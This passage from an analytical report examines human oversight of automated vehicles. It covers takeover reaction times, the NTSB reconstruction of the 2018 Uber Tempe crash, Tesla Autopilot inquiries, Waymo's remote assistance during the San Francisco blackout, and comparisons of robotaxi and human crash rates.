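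This difference affects how researchers measure drivers' reactions. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which uses data from real roads, notes that many interventions in level 2 cars follow no request, so there is no alarm to time them from. It measures the time from the driver's first action to the system's disengagement. That can show how a takeover unfolded, but not how long the driver took to notice the danger.

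### How long a takeover takes

Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators. A participant sits in a simulated automated car, often playing a game or watching a film, until an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears. Researchers then time how long the person takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average times from 129 studies. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

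Some of the longest takeover times are not a cause for concern, because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. In an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, they took nearly 20 seconds on average to take over.

In experiments that compared drivers with and without a handheld device, holding one added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time they took to take over. A statistical model that adjusted for other differences between the studies put the effect at only about 0.6 seconds, so its true size is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers took about half a second longer in traffic. In a handful of studies, drivers who got only a visual alert took 1.4 seconds longer than those who heard a sound or felt a vibration. Age made no consistent difference.

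At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, or 83 metres in three seconds. The distances in the table include another 48 metres for braking at 8 metres per second squared, a rate a car can manage on a dry road.

| Driver's situation | Average takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance to a complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for an obvious red stop sign on the screen | 0.87 seconds | 24 metres | 72 metres |
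| All 520 averages | 2.72 seconds | 76 metres | 124 metres |
| Holding a device | 3.61 seconds | 100 metres | 149 metres |

Slow drivers matter more than average ones because they are the ones who crash. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. In the experiments, people responded about one second faster to their second takeover than to their first, whereas a driver on the road may go months before a first real emergency. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a safe warning time.

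A quick response also doesn't mean that the driver is in control. ISO 21959, an international standard, measures takeover time from the request to the start of manual driving, which *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) interprets as the driver's first conscious input. By this measure, a driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane still has a short takeover time. In *Highly automated driving*, a study of individual abilities, working memory was the best predictor of whether a driver would take over successfully, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. This makes sense if the hard part is understanding the traffic.

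*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that the main standards, from SAE and ISO, call for sufficient warning but set no specific time. Zhang and colleagues discuss one earlier review that judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that concluded ten seconds seemed adequate.

UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, also uses ten seconds. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. The rule therefore does not guarantee the driver ten seconds' notice of every danger.

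An automated car travelling at 100 km/h could hardly give its driver ten seconds' warning of an obstacle. It covers 278 metres in that time, so its sensors would have to recognise the obstacle at least that far away. The long-range radar on the test car that Uber was using in Arizona in 2018 reached 180 metres, a distance the car would cover in six and a half seconds at that speed. A long warning works well for things the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway. If a tyre is lying in the lane, the car has to brake or steer by itself, which is Bainbridge's answer to failures that happen too fast for people.

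### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h), with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The table follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

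| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would travel along the next lane | Kept looking down |
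| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, too close to steer around, and held off braking for one second | Looked up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control as the operator turned the wheel | Steered left |

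The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had detected something in the road in plenty of time, but it could not predict where the woman was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crossing, even though operators said they routinely met such pedestrians.

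Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software did not brake. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, it waited a second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to act, but it did not alert the operator when this pause began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after the pause, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. Braking at the permitted limit as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force.

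Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a separate track test with a dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

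The operator, whom prosecutors later charged, streamed a television show on a phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The shorter figure assumes that the operator first saw her after the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a bend don't usually look beyond their own lane. Stopping would have taken 2.1 seconds, so the operator would have had to brake within about 1.9 seconds. The average takeover time in the simulator studies is longer than that. Uber's operators were supposed to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which should have made them faster, but even a conscientious operator would have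 had little time to spare.

The Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by the phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that seldom fails. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

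Uber had made the operator's job harder. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, who had to log unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times. The car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators using phones in the 11 months to February 2018.

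The crash is evidence against a design that left the emergency to a person, because the software sounded its alert too late for anyone to respond. It does not show how long someone who was trying to concentrate could have kept it up, because watching a television show is a deliberate choice.

### Crashes in cars that drivers supervise

Owners of level 2 cars do similar work to Uber's operator, but without the pay or the minimum of three weeks' training that the operator had. The NTSB found that inattention and too much reliance on the automation contributed to two earlier crashes in such cars, the Tesla crash with the white truck in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and another in Culver City, California, in 2018.

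In April 2024 the US regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot for which it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those crashes killed 14 people. Among the crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59, and for ten or more in 19 of those. Most of the drivers in the crashes NHTSA analysed braked or steered too late, or not at all.

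Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in the simulators, so most of these drivers had enough time to act but weren't watching. The figures don't show whether Autopilot causes more crashes than ordinary driving, because they leave out journeys without a crash.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which the driver must supervise, after dozens of reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights. The inquiry covered whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene. If a car stops at a red light and then suddenly sets off while the light is still red, even a driver who is watching may not stop it before it enters the junction.

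Supporters of partial automation argue that it makes driving less tiring and leaves people freer to watch the traffic. The research is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, 2025) note that some studies found an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

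Insurers' data have not shown a clear benefit either. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and its sister organisation published studies of Nissan and BMW cars. The studies found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, already did. Some cars with partial automation did crash less, but they also crashed less on slower roads where drivers were unlikely to be using it, so the reason may be something else about the cars, such as better headlights.

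### Whether monitoring keeps drivers attentive

Many cars check that the driver is paying attention. The simplest systems detect hands on the steering wheel, while others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes or head. Hands are a poor guide to attention because a driver can nudge the wheel without looking at the road. Bainbridge described a similar problem with plant operators, whose managers made them write down instrument readings to keep them alert, and observed that people can write numbers without noticing what they are.

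In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and judged 11 poor and only one acceptable. Later that year it published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond to the car's reminders sooner, so fewer reminders escalated. IIHS concluded that the reminders were effective at changing drivers' behavior but did not necessarily make them more attentive.

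In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings and checks through a software update. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry because cars with the update had crashed and owners could opt out of part of the update.

After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera to monitor the operator. If the operator looked away for several seconds, the system alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. In Tempe, an alert after three seconds would have sounded about three seconds before impact. Since the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, the operator would have had about 0.9 seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking.

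The report to the supervisor would probably have helped more. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, including seven times for at least three seconds. A supervisor who received the first report could have told the operator to pull over.

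## Can remote staff and emergency crews step in?

Nobody aboard a driverless taxi can take over, so help has to come from a remote employee or from someone who walks up to the car. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Their answers, and a power cut in San Francisco two months earlier, suggest that remote help usually works when one car is stuck but is much less reliable when hundreds are.

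### How a car asks for help

Nearly all the companies told Markey that their remote staff only give advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the remote staff at Aurora, a driverless lorry company, to dispatchers who give drivers information.

Motional, which develops robotaxis, described a typical request in its letter to Markey. A car comes to a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. The software detects uncertainty, stops the car, and sends the remote centre details of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The software then checks the surroundings again and proceeds only if the way is clear. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

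Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses a similar process, though its cars often keep driving while they wait. Requests range from checking whether a car is empty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents answer within seconds on average, and Waymo says the software usually resolves the question before they do.

Like Germany's technical supervisors, Waymo's agents respond to requests from the car, so they can't help with a hazard it has missed. Waymo says these requests are not meant for avoiding collisions. The agents do not watch cars continuously, so they are not "on the loop" in the usual sense.

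Agents also know less about the scene than someone in the car would. Motional's agents can use the exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin. They would not smell smoke or notice that a passenger had fainted.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes while watching a video of the road, so network delay matters. If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, the person sees the road as it was a quarter of a second ago, and each command takes another quarter of a second to arrive. In that half second, a car travels about 7 metres at 50 km/h, or about 2.2 metres at 10 mph, not counting the person's reaction time.

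Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its cars. It calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Staff can take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The low limit makes sense because a short delay does little harm at that speed.

The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures they later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff. His office included those figures in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

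| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they move the car themselves? | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | They can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but have done so only in training | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
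| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote advice. When an agent is giving advice, the seconds spent reading the question probably matter more than network delay. A police officer may wave a car forward and then change their mind while the agent is still typing.

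Markey also objects that Waymo's staff in the Philippines need only a local driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in American road rules, and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and speak to the police. The licence is a reasonable concern when an agent is answering a question about traffic law, but it matters little when the agent is checking whether someone left a bag on the seat.

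### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo told Markey that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any given time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the fleet at 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. Some of those cars will be charging or parked, so each assistant covers fewer than 43 cars in service. Waymo must employ at least 210 assistants to cover three shifts a day.

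These figures support Waymo's claim that people are not secretly driving its cars. Seventy assistants on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars make about 400,000 trips a week, so assistants can spend an average of at most 106 seconds on each trip. Requests for help could still be common, because if each took 20 seconds, the assistants could answer five on every trip.

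A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each request takes half a minute. Then 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, an average of 50 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. But if 800 cars reach dark traffic lights at the same moment, the last of them waits more than five minutes.

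The queue may not clear after that, because a car that gets through one dark junction soon reaches another. If the next one is a minute's drive away and the car needs help again, it spends only about one minute in six moving. Waymo would need around 270 assistants to prevent the queue, nearly four times as many as it has on duty. These request times and distances are invented, but something similar happened in San Francisco.

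### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But sometimes the software sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) later described the day to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first lights went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

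Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion, but Waymo cannot say how many. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

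Even so, a few badly placed cars did serious harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes on at least one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. California's 30-second limit for answering such calls came later. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked that the company take its cars off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

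The confirmation request is a form of prior approval. Waiting for a caseworker's approval harms a benefit claimant, but a car waiting in a junction also holds up everyone behind it. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and had not adapted them to a larger fleet. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

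Waymo's main remedy was to involve people less. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that its cars send staff fewer requests about dark traffic lights there, and an alert warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. This approach is sensible if the cars cross dark junctions as well as Waymo believes. It will help less in an earthquake, when each car may face a different problem, such as rubble, a burst water main or a crowd in the road.

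An earthquake could also cut the mobile network. Aurora and Waymo say their vehicles can find a safe place to stop without remote help. In San Francisco, however, some of Waymo's cars stayed in junctions when remote help was only delayed. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of driving automation rather than level 4, because it has not reached a minimal risk condition.

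Smith also suspects that robotaxi companies manage their queues of help requests badly. Some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could leave a car with permission to go but no room to move. Assistants might clear a street faster by starting with the car at the front.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to wait. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

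This account comes from the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staff did not cause the mistake.

The car had done the right thing until a person intervened, so the answer was a false override. It also exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance that their software will reject dangerous advice. The software can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there. But it had little basis for rejecting the answer about the bus, because it had requested help when it could not determine what the signals meant. It might have been able to reject the answer if it had treated "No" as one piece of evidence and kept the car stopped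 for as long as its cameras detected something like a stop arm.

It is unclear how many of the other violations involved an assistant. By late January, Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen citations for passing school buses in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo had recalled more than 3,000 cars in December to correct their software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March. If assistants caused some of the later violations, new software in the car would not have been enough to prevent them all.

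### When a car blocks an ambulance

On 1 March 2026 a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in central Austin. A Waymo car blocked the street as an ambulance tried to reach the victims, and the ambulance took another route. A police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and local officials said the car had not significantly hindered the response. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the officer got in and drove it. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Obstructed Ambulance Responding to Austin Mass Shooting* (2026) instead describes an officer speaking to Waymo through the car, which then moved by itself.

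Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymo cars queued at a nearby junction, with ambulances behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars left only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote staff, according to The Austin Chronicle.

Stopping one of these cars seems easier than making it leave. A person standing in front of the car is an obstacle even if the software misreads their gesture, but a wave to proceed works only if the software interprets it correctly. On 20 November 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix began to edge over fallen police tape at a crash scene. An officer stepped in front of the car and signalled for it to stop, which it did, according to Waymo's account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*. The officer then contacted Waymo's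 support staff, and the car backed up and drove away.

In its July 2026 letter about driverless cars interfering with emergency services, NHTSA pointed out that human drivers who do this can be fined or jailed. It told developers to work on the problem immediately and called them to meetings that month. A bill in Congress would make companies send emergency crews a guide to each vehicle, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

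Companies already train many crews. KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) reports that when the council made that call in September, Waymo replied that it had trained nearly 300 of the city's first responders. Training helps officers move a car faster, but they still have to leave other work to do it. At a hearing in March, San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed that first responders were removing too many of the cars.

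Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so even a trained officer cannot drive it. To move it, crews must use its touchscreen or call Tesla and show identification to a camera on the car, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*. An Austin fire captain worried that the screen might be cracked, have no power or not respond to gloved hands. There have been no reports of a Cybercab blocking an emergency crew, but firefighters could reasonably ask for a physical way to release the brakes and push the car aside.

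### How often the cars need help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars receive remote help. Waymo said that requests per mile are falling, and that the raw number is a poor guide to its software because cars often request help when they could safely continue without it. It also called the figure a trade secret. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, said that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could be misleading.

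Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the public can't judge claims about self-driving cars without knowing how much the cars depend on people. He has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing a bill that would require companies to report on their remote assistance (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A contributor to Streetsblog USA also wants regulators to know what remote staff may authorise, how companies record it, and how quickly they can withdraw that power.

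Waymo is right that a single total of requests would be misleading, because it would count a question about a dirty seat the same as one about a school bus. That is a reason to publish a separate rate for each kind of request. Motional has already released similar figures, telling Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Without the total number of interactions, these percentages don't show whether its cars need less help overall.

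The claim of trade secrecy is weaker for safety figures. In early January Waymo cited trade secrecy when it refused to say how many times its cars had stopped during the power cut, but it released the number voluntarily three weeks later. At the March hearing it still would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

An outside company, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice. The audit covered training and procedures, but it doesn't show how often assistants give wrong answers. Waymo already measures its assistants' accuracy and speed, so each month it could publish their error rate for questions about traffic law and the longest time a car waited for an answer.

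## Does requiring a person make the roads safer or less safe?

Requiring a safety operator aboard a driverless car might prevent some crashes, but the operator's wages make each ride more expensive, and some passengers may respond by driving themselves. Whether the requirement makes the roads safer depends on whether human drivers or automated cars crash more often, how many miles shift to human drivers and how many crashes the operators can prevent.

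### How often Waymo's cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with its estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
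|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. For all injury crashes, the range is about 80% to 85%. Both ranges leave out the uncertainty in the human figures.

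Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 instead of an estimated 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88, and better software can't do much about an inattentive driver behind the car.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study covers 56.7 million miles and has similar results. Waymo reports that injury crashes were 96% less common at intersections and that crashes injuring pedestrians were 92% less common. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving newer cars. Waymo's use of new cars with good brakes therefore explains little of the difference.

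Waymo carried out or took part in all of this research, so *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a useful outside check. The researchers started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to the US regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police.

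Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (0.28 compared with 1.49), with an interval of 68% to 89%.

The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had just two crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but with only three such crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's own, larger dataset has nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an estimated 65 for human drivers, so the higher early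 rate was probably due to chance.

### How researchers estimate the human rate

Self-driving car companies have had to report very minor collisions, while people often don't report crashes. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers in the US fail to report more than half of all crashes and about a third of those with injuries.

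Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out robotaxi crashes that were too minor for most people to report. Waymo instead raises the human crash rate, because it assumes police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes per mile.

These choices make a large difference in San Francisco, where Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The lower estimate covers a much wider area, including Oakland, and leaves out unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below the first estimate and 47% below the second. The second comparison is harsh on Waymo, because its figure includes minor injuries that people might not report.

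A fair comparison also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a single crash can involve two human drivers. In 2022 the US had about 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi company's record with the crash rate would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

Waymo's injury rate is low partly because its cars sometimes drive empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the Institute's study, the Waymo car had no one inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't explain why its cars had fewer crashes of all kinds.

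### Deaths, freeways and blocked roads

Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Americans drive about 100 million miles for each road death, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. By the same method, one death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

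Simulation can partly fill the gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation tests only the situations its designers chose.

The comparisons also leave out freeways. In November 2026 California's DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The same article counts 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California this year, 536 of which involved a Waymo. These totals aren't adjusted for mileage, so they mostly reflect which company drives the most.

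The figures also don't cover snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates. They combine years of different software versions, so they can't show that the latest update is safe. They leave out cases where a robotaxi delays an ambulance, and although they include crashes in which another car hits a Waymo stopped in the road, they exclude those in which two other cars collide while trying to get around it.

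### Tesla and the other companies

Most companies don't publish how far their driverless cars travel, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash instead, which lets it include every company that reports to the regulator. This method can show what goes wrong but not how often.

Tesla's early robotaxis seemed to crash more than human drivers even with a safety monitor aboard. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, compared with 1.6 for average Americans at one crash every 500,000 miles. That benchmark appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. At the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the human total would be about 2.6, and Tesla's rate would be about five times as high, rather than eight or nine. Many of Tesla's crashes may also have been too minor for a person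 to report. Electrek drew attention to the monitors, whose only job was to prevent crashes, but there is no way to know how many crashes the cars would have had without them.

Tesla's more recent results are better. It reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). Tesla estimated that human drivers would have caused nine injuries over that distance, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026). By the rule of three, the true rate could be almost one injury crash per million miles, which would be worse than Waymo's. Tesla's driverless taxis also keep to slower streets. The median speed just before the 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data was 1 mph.

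Removing the monitors did not necessarily make Tesla's cars safer. The company presumably removed them as the software improved, and its figure for driverless miles excludes trips with monitors.

### RAND's case against waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would cost lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios.

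| | Introduce early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with the average driver | 10% better | Almost perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars improve as they drive and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. They also have 20 more years to save lives. Introducing the cars early saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran.

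However, the model does not forecast any of these developments. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that users have to supply the growth in traffic, how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. If the cars start out safer than human drivers and only get better, introducing them earlier will almost inevitably save lives. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative". Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless car company, though RAND says this did not influence the work.

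Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and Kalra and Groves at RAND had thought it implausible that the cars could improve quickly without widespread use. But after only 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Waymo had done much of its testing with safety drivers, so keeping a person aboard during development did not stop the software from becoming safe.

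This weakens the case for releasing a car that is barely safer than a human driver, because its makers may be able to improve it first. But it strengthens the case against holding back a car that is already much safer. Waymo estimated that, while driving 4 million miles a week, it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that rate, stopping the service for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes, or about 22 if the true human crash rate is half of Waymo's estimate.

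### When a person aboard would cause more crashes

Suppose that human drivers have 2.0 injury crashes per million miles and automated cars have 0.8. Automated cars drive 100 million miles a year, so they have 80 injury crashes. The government then requires a safety operator in every automated car. Fares rise, so people drive 30 million of those miles themselves.

They have 60 crashes, while the automated cars have 56 over the remaining 70 million miles. The total is 116, which is 36 more than before. To break even, the operators must prevent 36 of the 56 crashes, or 64%.

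Let *h* be the human crash rate, *a* the automated rate and *s* the share of miles that moves to human drivers. To keep total crashes from rising, operators must prevent a share *s*(*h* − *a*)/((1 − *s*)*a*) of the crashes on the remaining automated miles. The table varies each input, still starting from 100 million miles. The fifth and sixth rows use the injury rates that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers and Waymo.

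| Human rate | Automated rate | Miles moved | Change in crashes if operators prevent none | Crashes left to prevent | Share operators must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 30% | +36 | 56 | 64% |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 10% | +12 | 72 | 17% |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 40% | +48 | 48 | 100% |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 30% | +12 | 112 | 11% |
| 1.49 | 0.28 | 30% | +36 | 20 | Impossible |
| 1.49 | 0.28 | 10% | +12 | 25 | 48% |
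| 2.0 | 2.5 | 30% | −15 | 175 | None |

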